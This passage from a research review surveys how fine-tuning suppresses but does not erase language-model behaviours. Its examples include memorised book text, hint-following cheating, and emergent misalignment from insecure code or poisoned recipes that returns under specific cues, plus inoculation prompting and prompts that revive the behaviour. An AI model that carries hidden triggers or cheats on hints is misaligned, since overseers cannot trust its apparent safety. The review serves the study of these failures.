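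Five other randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results, so the effect was not specific to Murakami. Training on public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf worked about as well. Training on machine-written stories in the same task format produced almost no long passages, which suggests that learning the task is not enough to bring the behaviour back.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text must overlap with the model's pretraining data for the suppressed behaviour to return. That is plausible, but machine-written stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style, and this comparison used only one test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on human-written fiction too recent to be in any model's pretraining data would help separate the two explanations.

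The clearest evidence of suppression comes from Llama-3.1-405B, because its developer released both the base model and the instruction-tuned version:

| Llama-3.1-405B | Coverage of the tested books |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.5 to 24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7 to 80.3% |

The base model's longest match was 2,680 words. Instruction tuning hid most of this text, and fine-tuning on books by a different author, Murakami, recovered much of it. The same happened with two French novels, even though the fine-tuning was entirely in English. Instruction tuning may have overwritten the text that didn't return, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out.

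These results show that the weights hold enough information to regenerate long stretches of particular books, though not in order and at a known place, as a file would. Of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different passage than the one the prompt described, and models tended to produce passages similar in content to the one described. Memorised text presumably consists of very strong next-word predictions, which determine the output once the model has started on the right words. If so, instruction tuning could stop a model from reproducing a whole chapter by making the chapter's opening unlikely.

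Famous books are an extreme case, though. The models reproduced more of the books that had more Goodreads ratings (a rank correlation of 0.70), presumably because popular books appear more often in pretraining data. Material that appeared only a few times in that data might not survive instruction tuning as well.

### Two behaviours and three criteria

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of suppressing unwanted behaviour in two model organisms. It judges each method by how much it reduces the behaviour, how well the reduction survives further training, and how much general ability the model keeps.

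The first model organism cheats on multiple-choice questions by following hints in the prompt that point to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. The cheating rate is the share of questions on which the model answers correctly without the hint but gives the hinted wrong answer with it. The second model organism was trained on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' experiment and gives harmful answers to many kinds of questions.

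To suppress the cheating, He and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and a correct answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this supervised training cut the cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%. Accuracy on questions without hints recovered from 45.5% to 57.2%, nearly the original model's level. Plain supervised training therefore did well on the first and third criteria.

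To test durability, they trained the suppressed models again on the data that had created the cheating, in which four fifths of the questions had hints. In a separate test, they used 6,000 worked solutions in mathematics and programming that had nothing to do with hints. These are GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rates:

| Suppression method | At first | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
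| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The first 500 examples had little effect, and the next 1,500 undid much of the suppression. Reasoning data, which a customer might use without meaning to restore the behaviour, nearly doubled its rate in the supervised model. But the insecure-code organism's harmful answers did not return after training on the reasoning data, and they became rarer in the version suppressed by supervised training.

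### Training from partly misaligned answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning stops providing useful feedback once the bad behaviour is rare. PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), He and colleagues' own method, addresses this weakness.

The version they use, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares every reward r with the group's average:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

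Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the cheating task, a correct answer gets a reward of +1 and the planted answer gets −1. If a model cheats on 6% of attempts, about 78% of groups of four contain no cheating. When every answer in such a group is correct, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the group. The model also gets little practice at recovering once an answer has started to go wrong.

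PEARL supplies that practice. Before suppression begins, it collects bad answers from the model organism and cuts them off at random points. During training, the model sometimes starts from the bare prompt and sometimes continues one of these fragments, which might end just after "the hint says the answer should be E". If one of four continuations still reaches the correct answer (reward 1) and three give E (reward −1), the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The successful continuation gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Only the continuation counts towards the update, so the model isn't trained to write the bad opening.

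Including the fragments in training isn't enough by itself. He and colleagues also tried supervised training in which each fragment led into a fixed correction and a good answer. After 2,000 cheating examples, that model's rate was 35.4%, no better than with ordinary supervised training. PEARL also generates up to three times as many answers as their standard reinforcement learning. When they gave standard reinforcement learning the same number in the insecure-code experiment, PEARL's effect still lasted longer, with 0.1% misaligned answers against 1.5% after 18,000 insecure-code examples.

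The effect of plain supervised training outlasted PEARL's in one smaller model, Qwen3-4B. With both methods, the model cheated about 7.5% of the time after 500 examples of further training, but after 2,000 the supervised version cheated much less than the PEARL version. He et al. attribute this to the supervised data targeting the hint directly. However, the supervised data also did so for GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL worked much better, so the difference between the models remains unexplained.

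### Whether the cheating had survived

The return of the cheating seems to fit the relearning argument. Based on the study's settings, creating the organism took about 190 updates and raised the cheating rate by 44 points from the original model's 26.1%. After suppression, about 16 updates on the same data raised it by 30 points.

Yet each of the 16 updates used four times as many examples as the earlier ones, and most of the original rise may have come early. Settling the matter would require giving the original GPT-OSS-20B the same 16 updates, but He et al. report no such fresh-learning control for the cheating organism.

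Misleading hints swayed the original GPT-OSS-20B in 26.1% of cases, before it had any training in cheating. The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% with reasoning data may therefore be only a partial return to that earlier behaviour, rather than a return of the planted one.

For the insecure-code organism, the study does include something like a control. One row of results, labelled "Base", starts at about 1.5% misaligned answers, far below the organism's 29.5%, so it is apparently the original model. The table shows misaligned answers as He and colleagues trained it and the suppressed models on insecure code:

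| Starting model | No insecure code | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, apparently | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Supervised suppression | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| PEARL after brief supervised training | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The original model became misaligned faster than either suppressed model became misaligned again, which suggests that the suppressed models' earlier misalignment did not speed up its return.

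The two suppressed models may still have kept some misalignment. Unlike the original model, both had gone through safety training, which could have slowed their return to misalignment more than any leftover misalignment sped it up. A fairer control would be a model that had the same safety training but had never seen insecure code. If it resisted insecure code even better than the suppressed models did, the difference would suggest that they had kept some misalignment.

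### Elasticity

One proposed reason for quick reversion is that pretraining uses so much more data than fine-tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches the softer spring more, and in the analogy a dataset's size is its stiffness. For each dataset i, they derive

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

F is the strength of a disturbance, such as a little further training, and |Dᵢ| is the size of the dataset. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the model's predictions are from that dataset, and Δ is the change the disturbance causes. Since F is the same for both datasets, the change is larger for the smaller one.

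Olmo 3 had 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of later training, so by the theorem, a small disturbance would move it roughly 130 times as far from its later training as from its pretraining. This number is only illustrative because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

The derivation treats training as data compression. A model that predicts text well can encode it in few bits, and Ji and colleagues ask how a model of limited size would best compress all its datasets together. They assume that the datasets are distinct and independent, that the frequencies of different texts in each follow a power law, and that the disturbance is much smaller than the fine-tuning set. They consider the power-law assumption the theory's main weakness.

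A bigger problem, I would argue on the mathematics alone, is the order of training.

The formula pools all the training data and ignores the order in which the model was trained on it. Fine-tuning data makes up less than 1% of that pool, so under the formula it should have little influence. But chat models follow their fine-tuning almost all the time, so the data used last evidently has more influence than its share of the total would suggest.

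The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, though they have weaknesses too. Ji and colleagues saved successive stages of a fine-tuning run, then trained earlier stages on later stages' answers and vice versa. Training later stages on earlier stages' answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although one difference was as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. But a later stage has already passed through the earlier one, so it may return more easily because that state is recent, whatever happened in pretraining.

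Ji and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more of the positive or safe examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. A higher starting point leaves more room to fall, but it doesn't explain why they ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining, which Ji and colleagues attribute to a stronger pull back towards pretraining. But larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn anything. Only a base model trained on the same negative or unsafe examples could show how much of the fall was ordinary learning.

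### A formula for rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, follow what a single training step does. Let s be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, for example a refusal of a harmful request. In the simplest case, where each answer is one token, a step of size η changes s by

Δs = η · s(1 − s) · [ Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ − s·Σaᵢ² + (1 − s)·Σbᵢ² ]

Here aᵢ is the share of answer i among the model's aligned answers, bᵢ is its share among the model's other answers, and pᵢ is its share in the training data. The first sum is the driving force, which is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. The remaining two terms are the rebound force.

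The sum Σaᵢ² measures how narrow the aligned answers are. It is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words, and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely harmful answers. It is then trained on data containing only answers it practically never gives, so the driving force is close to zero. Dividing the change in s by s(1 − s) gives the change in log-odds. The log-odds of refusing fall by 0.89η if the model has a single fixed refusal, but by only 0.08η if it has ten equally likely ones.

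Despite its name, the rebound force comes from how supervised training works, not from a pull towards the model's pretraining, which doesn't appear in the formula. Each training step raises the probability of the answers in the data and lowers that of the model's current answers in proportion to how likely they are, so the downward push is strongest for a model that relies on one answer. If the new data had exactly the model's current mix of answers, the two effects would cancel. When most answers are misaligned, the rebound force usually favours aligned ones.

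The full version covers multi-token answers and adds a matrix that describes how training on one piece of text affects predictions on another. It holds for small steps of supervised fine-tuning on limited data, provided this matrix stays fairly stable. Huang and colleagues don't extend it to pretraining, and they leave reinforcement learning for later work.

Their experiments on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters fit the formula's general predictions. Models trained to be safe quickly became less safe when trained on unsafe answers, and models trained on bad advice recovered just as readily when trained on good advice. The researchers also trained models to refuse in four ways, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers in ten styles. Among models that started out equally safe, those with narrower refusal training lost their safety faster, even when the later data were ordinary instructions.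 The researchers therefore recommend varied safety data.

### Equal behaviour with different histories

Huang and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to a proper relearning test. They trained models on one kind of answer for varying lengths of time, then on the opposite kind until the behaviour returned to its original level. For safety and for the tone of film reviews, they accepted only models within half a percentage point of that level. They then repeated the first training, and models learned faster the longer they had originally been trained on it.

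The formula suggests how models that behave alike can differ in this way. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of the time, and the training data always use one particular refusal. Half of the first model's refusals use that wording, but only 1% of the second's do. If all their other answers are extremely varied, the first training step raises the refusal rate nearly 50 times as much in the first model as in the second. A preference for certain words could therefore be all that survives suppression.

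The researchers found that Gemma-2-2B kept traces of a preference for the safe answers from its first round of training, even after reverse training had returned its safety rate to the original level. In one run, the average token in those answers was still about 25% more probable than in the base model when the first round had lasted 128 steps, and about 40% more probable when it had lasted 1,024. There would have been no such difference if the reverse training had simply returned the model to its pretrained state.

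Part of the increase may come from the reverse training, which used unsafe answers to the same questions and so covered the same subjects. Testing a model that had only the reverse training would show how large that part is.

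## Prompts that bring suppressed behaviour back

A differently worded prompt can sometimes bring back an old behaviour without further training. Fine-tuning changes the model most on inputs that resemble the training prompts, so on less similar inputs the model may still tend to give its earlier answer. If the behaviour came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, a prompt that resembles the examples from that round can also revive it. Most of the recent evidence concerns behaviours introduced by fine-tuning, so it is less informative about what survives from pretraining.

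### Why the effect of training depends on the input

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, work this out for a very small network that stores facts. Each fact has a key k, a list of numbers that represents its subject, and the network's first layer turns the key into a hidden state h. When the network trains on n new facts, the hidden state of an old fact a changes at the rate

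dhₐ/dt = −(1/n) Σ (k_b · kₐ) δ_b

Here δ_b is the gradient of the error on new fact b, and the product k_b · kₐ measures how much the two keys overlap. An old fact does not change if its key doesn't overlap with any new key.

The same idea can be applied loosely to prompts. Suppose a model has two possible answers, the old one leads by 3 in log-odds, and fine-tuning reduces that lead by 5 times the prompt's overlap with the training prompts. The old answer's probability falls to 12% when the overlap is 1, but only to 88% when the overlap is 0.2.

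In Palit and colleagues' network, all the keys had something in common, so training on new facts moved every old hidden state in the same direction, towards the kind of answer that was common in the new data. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, although for most of them the correct answer still ranked first among that group's answers. When the researchers removed the part of the weight change that caused the shared shift, recall returned almost entirely. A prompt that ruled out the new kind of answer might have had a similar effect, but they did not test prompts.

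According to Palit and colleagues, Kotha and colleagues showed that a different prompt can restore capabilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. This looks more like misidentifying the user's task than losing knowledge. The speed of the decline is another hint that the knowledge remains. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, and retraining could recover almost all of it.

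Jain and colleagues' toy model is the clearest example of a prompt bringing back a skill that certainly came from pretraining. After fine-tuning, it could still count a's when given an instruction that the fine-tuning hadn't used.

### Poisoned fish recipes

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that picked up a bad behaviour from fine-tuning and then seemed to lose it after a standard remedy. Conditional misalignment is their term for harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training data.

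In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Between 10 and 30% were for fish or seafood and included something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves. The rest were safe recipes without fish. They then asked the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment, along with a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. For GPT-4o with 20% poisoned recipes, they highlight three questions:

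| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, maritime version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored | 0% | 8.7% |

The researchers excluded recipes from the answers they counted, so the misaligned answers are not just more poisoned recipes. The rates are low. With 100 answers per question, 8.7% is about nine answers. The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

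### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

The effect was much larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the original insecure-code examples with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. Their cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples but doesn't ask for anything harmful.

Without this instruction, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. With the instruction, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% when 20% of the examples were insecure code, and rose only to 25.0% and 43.3% at 90%. Diluting the insecure code therefore did little to weaken the models' response to the instruction. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code.

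DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, and did so again when the researchers replaced the code with bad security advice and made the cue a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

The researchers also trained the misaligned model on good conversations, as a developer might after discovering the problem. After 10,000 of these, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding instruction, roughly ten times as often as without it. The original GPT-4o gave none. But 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions. The researchers present this as the same kind of failure as the mixed training, and in principle it is, but I put more weight on the gap between 0.41% and 22.3%. Training on good conversations afterwards removed far more of the conditional behaviour than mixing them in did, even though it used fewer good examples for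 each bad one.

A simple model suggests why. Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning has an unconditional effect, which applies to every prompt, and a conditional one, which depends on the context. Let the log-odds of a misaligned answer be u + c·x, where x is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 otherwise. Bad examples all contain the cue, so they raise both u and c. Good examples don't contain it, so they lower only u. With invented numbers:

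| Training | u | c | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −6 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bad examples only | −3 | 3 | 4.7% | 50% |
| Bad examples, then good ones | −6 | 3 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Bad and good examples mixed | −6 | 5 | 0.2% | 27% |

When good and bad examples are mixed, the good ones keep u low throughout training, so the model can fit the bad ones only by raising c further. When the good examples come afterwards, nothing raises c any more. Real good examples would probably also lower c a little, because every prompt shares some features with the bad data.

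Here, fine-tuning created the link between Python formatting and misalignment. But the answers that follow this cue cover many subjects besides code, including some, such as gender roles, that were absent from the insecure-code examples. That material presumably comes from pretraining.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a way to stop a model from generalising an unwanted trait in its training data. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the trait, and they leave it out when they use the model. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, adding "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. The resulting model answered other questions in English, often in capitals.

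The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. For example, if an instruction raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 95%, training's initial push towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05 in the simplest case. Any remaining learning about writing Spanish happens with the instruction present.

The content of the instruction matters. In the insecure-code experiment, telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors prevented most of the broad misalignment. A nearly identical instruction that didn't mention errors had no such effect. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also worked, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

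However, Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could easily bring the misalignment back, including, to their surprise, "You write secure code".

The security-course control from the original insecure-code experiment can be seen as an early case of inoculation, because the user gave a reason for wanting flawed code. When Dubiński and colleagues tested that control again, GPT-4.1 trained on the course data was almost never misaligned on ordinary questions. But 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, even though the prompt also stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. For GPT-4o, the rate with that prompt was only 0.3%.

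### How an opposite instruction becomes a cue

If every training example contains the same sentence, the data doesn't show which property of the sentence matters. The model could link the trait to the meaning of "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the word "evil", or to the sentence's form. "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" shares nearly all of these properties. A person would treat the word "not" as decisive, but no training example pairs that word with good behaviour.

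In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities separately in three experiments with Qwen models. They tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, sentences of the same form with unrelated adjectives such as "surprising, mysterious", and harmless remarks containing the words "evil" and "good". All three kinds could bring back the unwanted trait.

In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, prompts that had little in common with the inoculation sentence also brought back the suppressed behaviour. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" sentence gave misaligned answers when told to be maximally truth-seeking. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not.

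Another of their experiments shows why such controls are necessary. The training set had 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with an unusual formatting instruction, and 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the formatting instruction was present. The researchers then trained ten models with the added sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They discarded one run in which this failed. These are the rates with different system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation:

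| System prompt at test time | Without inoculation | With inoculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | at most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation sentence | 0% | nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | from 0% to about 90%, depending on the model |

Inoculation clearly created the response to the inoculation sentence, since the same sentence had the opposite effect on the other models. The "be funny" result is harder to interpret because that prompt already more than doubled the rate without inoculation. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some inoculated models. When the inoculation sentence was instead about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

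*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found the same problem with role-play prompts, which in some experiments raised the unwanted trait in every fine-tuned model, inoculated or not, to 0.12 to 0.30 above the base model's score. The paper therefore compares inoculated models under role-play with fine-tuned models that had no inoculation, which seems the right baseline for any claim that inoculation created a cue.

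### Predicting which prompts will work

The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to whether it will revive a behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked at the model's activations instead. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five kinds of bad advice, with the "malicious, evil" sentence as inoculation. On average, the inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation sentence. In other experiments, they trained models to write in another language and used inoculation to suppress capital letters.

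For every test prompt they recorded the activations at its last token, before the model had written anything. They then measured the cosine similarity between these activations and the average for the inoculated training examples. For comparison, they used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the test prompt was to the inoculation sentence. These are the rank correlations between each measure and how strongly the prompts brought the behaviour back:

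| | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The activations predict better than the text measure in every row, but the researchers could choose the layer that worked best, and the text measure had no comparable setting.

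I'm less sure this explains why the prompts work. Activations at the end of a prompt already reflect what the model is about to write, which in the inoculated training examples is capitals. Any prompt that leads the model to write capitals should therefore produce similar activations, whatever the reason. This concern is strongest for the capital-letter results, because the chosen layers are at or next to the end of the network, where the activations nearly determine the first token. The misalignment results come from earlier layers and are more interesting. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Changing the activations directly, while keeping the prompt the same, would better test whether they cause the behaviour.

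Even as a correlation, the measure could help a developer rank thousands of candidate prompts without generating any answers. But it requires the activations from the inoculated training examples, so it can't find cues for a behaviour nobody knows about.

### Training on the model's own answers

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its Claude models, and its researchers reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. That training used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers and written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether these features of the training explain why inoculation seemed to work better there.

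They used trivia questions with confidently wrong answers, and an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful answers to everything else. Each model trained either on its own wrong answers (on-policy data) or on another model's. These are the rates of misaligned answers to the usual eight questions when the inoculation prompt was present at test time:

| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
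| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

A model's own answers are fairly probable under the prompt that produced them, so training on them changes the model less. To test this in more detail, the researchers collected wrong answers from five models and ranked them by how probable each was for the model being trained. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable answers and 8.7% after training on the fourth most probable. Qwen3-32B's rates were 2.7% and 15.8%, so Qwen too ends up less misaligned when the training answers are close enough to what it would have written. In the main comparison, the researchers had removed any answer that was over eight words long or contained a word beginning with "s", which may have moved even Qwen's own answers away from its usual style.

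On-policy data worked even better when the inoculation was a classroom explanation. In a classroom context, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time after training on another model's insecure code and 0% of the time after training on its own.

Reasoning traces gave a less consistent benefit. With the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 3.1% of the time after training on Qwen's answers and written reasoning, and 6.3% after training on the same examples without the reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues also compare these figures with the 18.4% in the table, but the training answers for that result had at most eight words, while those in the reasoning experiment had at least 20. Only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1% isolates the effect of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B was misaligned 17.0% of the time when its training data included DeepSeek's reasoning, no better than without it.

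None of this work used reinforcement learning, so it supports Anthropic's result only indirectly. It suggests that inoculation leaves a weaker cue when the model was already likely to produce the training text.

### Giving the model counterexamples

If the cue is too broad because every training example contains it, including some examples without it should help. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried this with data in which nearly every example showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one case, the model was meant to learn French but not the habit of writing in capitals. They paired the 5% of examples without the unwanted trait with varied prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt. They repeated these examples to make up a quarter of the training, and used the inoculation prompt with the rest.

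In all six of their experiments, prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait then produced it less often than they did after ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples accounted for part of the improvement, but the varied prompts also mattered, because repeating the examples just as often with the inoculation prompt attached gave worse results. Mistakes in sorting the data mattered mainly when bad examples ended up among the supposedly clean ones, which brought much of the problem back. Clean examples among the inoculated ones did little harm.

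The model still showed the trait when asked for it directly. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened this response roughly in proportion, but didn't remove it.

Riché and colleagues replace the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter, which a user cannot type as a cue. They first train this adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then attach it, frozen, while a second adapter learns from the mixed data. They discard the first adapter after training. In the three experiments where inoculation prompting had created unexpected cues, the researchers found none with the simplest version of this method, and an automated search for harmful prompts found none either. However, the model also learns less of the wanted trait, and versions that kept more of it also left more cues.

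### Accidental cues in ordinary training data

All these experiments used data that researchers had designed to cause problems. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found similar cues in models that developers had trained for general use. Developers typically build fine-tuning data from many separate datasets, or chunks, such as one for coding and another for declining requests. Each chunk has characteristic wording and layout, which the model can learn to treat as signals for the behaviour in that chunk.

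Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, never disagreed in 20 attempts when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?", but began by disagreeing every time when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?". It could evidently do the sum, since in a similar case it denied that 5+8=13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues found this and other failures with an automated search for bad responses, so their results don't show how often users encounter them.

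Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's training data, so the researchers turned to Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released theirs. They traced several odd habits to particular chunks:

- Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with computer code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding set.
- When mathematics problems contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, the model was more likely to write code for a mathematics tool it didn't have, and to invent the tool's output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems raised this by 50% and lowered accuracy.
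- When logic questions had the layout of its data-extraction examples, the model wrote 70% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 14%. A different model, Qwen2-7B, barely reacted to the same change.

The logic questions are the closest example of a suppressed ability. Tülu 3 reasoned step by step when the same questions came in their original layout, so someone who tested it only in the data-extraction layout would have underestimated its ability to reason.

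Murray and colleagues had the training data, so they could also test the cause by changing the data and training again. About 250 examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the rejections from the data reduced this error, and so did adding questions in the same form with true claims and normal answers. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

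Further reinforcement learning was a less reliable fix. It strengthened some of Tülu 3's accidental habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. Placing other text before the question often helped restore the suppressed behaviour. Even example exchanges in which the model rejected a claim made it less likely to reject the next true claim, presumably because the training examples had no text before the question.

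Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", and 93% of the training examples for such problems ended the same way. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the data and trained again from the same base model, it never appeared. The phrase may well have been in the pretraining data, but the habit of ending these answers with it came entirely from fine-tuning.

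## What fine-tuning does overwrite

Most of the evidence so far concerns behaviour that came back. To find out what fine-tuning destroys, researchers have to count everything a model could do beforehand but can't do afterwards. Average test scores measure this poorly, because new correct answers can hide the loss of old ones.

### Counting answers one by one

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models' answers to each question before and after training. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each, with these results:

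| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before training | 55 | 15 |
| Wrong before training | 15 | 15 |

The model scores 70% both before and after fine-tuning, but it has lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others. Harmon and colleagues argue that the gains don't cancel the losses, because someone who needs the name of one US president isn't helped by the name of another.

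Some of the 15 lost answers may only have been lucky guesses. On four-option questions, guessing produces about one right answer for every three wrong ones, so 30 wrong answers before training suggest about 10 lucky ones. The corrected measure of forgetting is

F − (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

Here F is the share of answers that went from right to wrong, a and b are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. In the example, this gives 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.30, or 12%. The same correction applies to the gains.

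This correction is probably too small. The formula assumes that the model later misses the 10 questions it got right by luck as often as any others, 30% of the time. But a model guessing again at random would miss 75% of them, so chance could explain 7.5 of the losses instead of 3. Real models often repeat their guesses, which reduces this error. Intellect-2, which seems to have hardly changed in its last round of training, lost only 1.3% by this measure. Still, small differences between models may be noise.

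Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sets of questions. These are the corrected figures for some models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as shares of all questions:

| Training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small reasoning set (s1.1) | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Instruction tuning (Qwen2.5-Instruct) | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Large, mixed reasoning set (OpenThinker3) | 8.4% | 9.7% |
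| Continued pretraining on mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math) | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Large code set (Nemotron Code Reasoning) | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Large mathematics set (OpenMath2) | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Fine-tuning on large, narrow training sets caused the largest losses. OpenMath2's starting model answered 54.5% of questions correctly without guessing, and OpenMath2 lost more than half of those correct answers. Larger models generally lost less, and s1.1's losses fell to 3.9% at 32 billion parameters. Losses did not differ systematically between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although the models compared also differed in their data and starting points.

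How far the weights move is a poor guide to how much a model forgets. Training changed s1.1's weights by 0.6% of their overall size, and it changed those of Qwen2.5-Coder, which had extensive further pretraining on code, by 87%. Yet the 7-billion-parameter versions of the two models lost almost the same share of answers, 7.7% and 7.6% respectively.

The heaviest losses were often in the culture and knowledge categories. Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B lose 25.3% of the answers in culture and 20.6% in knowledge, but only 5.9% in science and technology. The labels "culture" and "knowledge" are misleading, because the culture category consists of one test about sport and one that asks for film recommendations, and the knowledge category includes counting objects. Losses were much smaller on the science and liberal arts exams, which test facts more directly.

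Some measured losses also come from how models format their answers. When the researchers put questions to coding models in a chat format, the models often buried the answer in program code, which made forgetting look severe. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few example questions. Other models wrote out a number when the test required the letter next to it. Harmon and colleagues warn that a model may still have the knowledge even when it no longer gives the right answer.

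### Facts the model half knew

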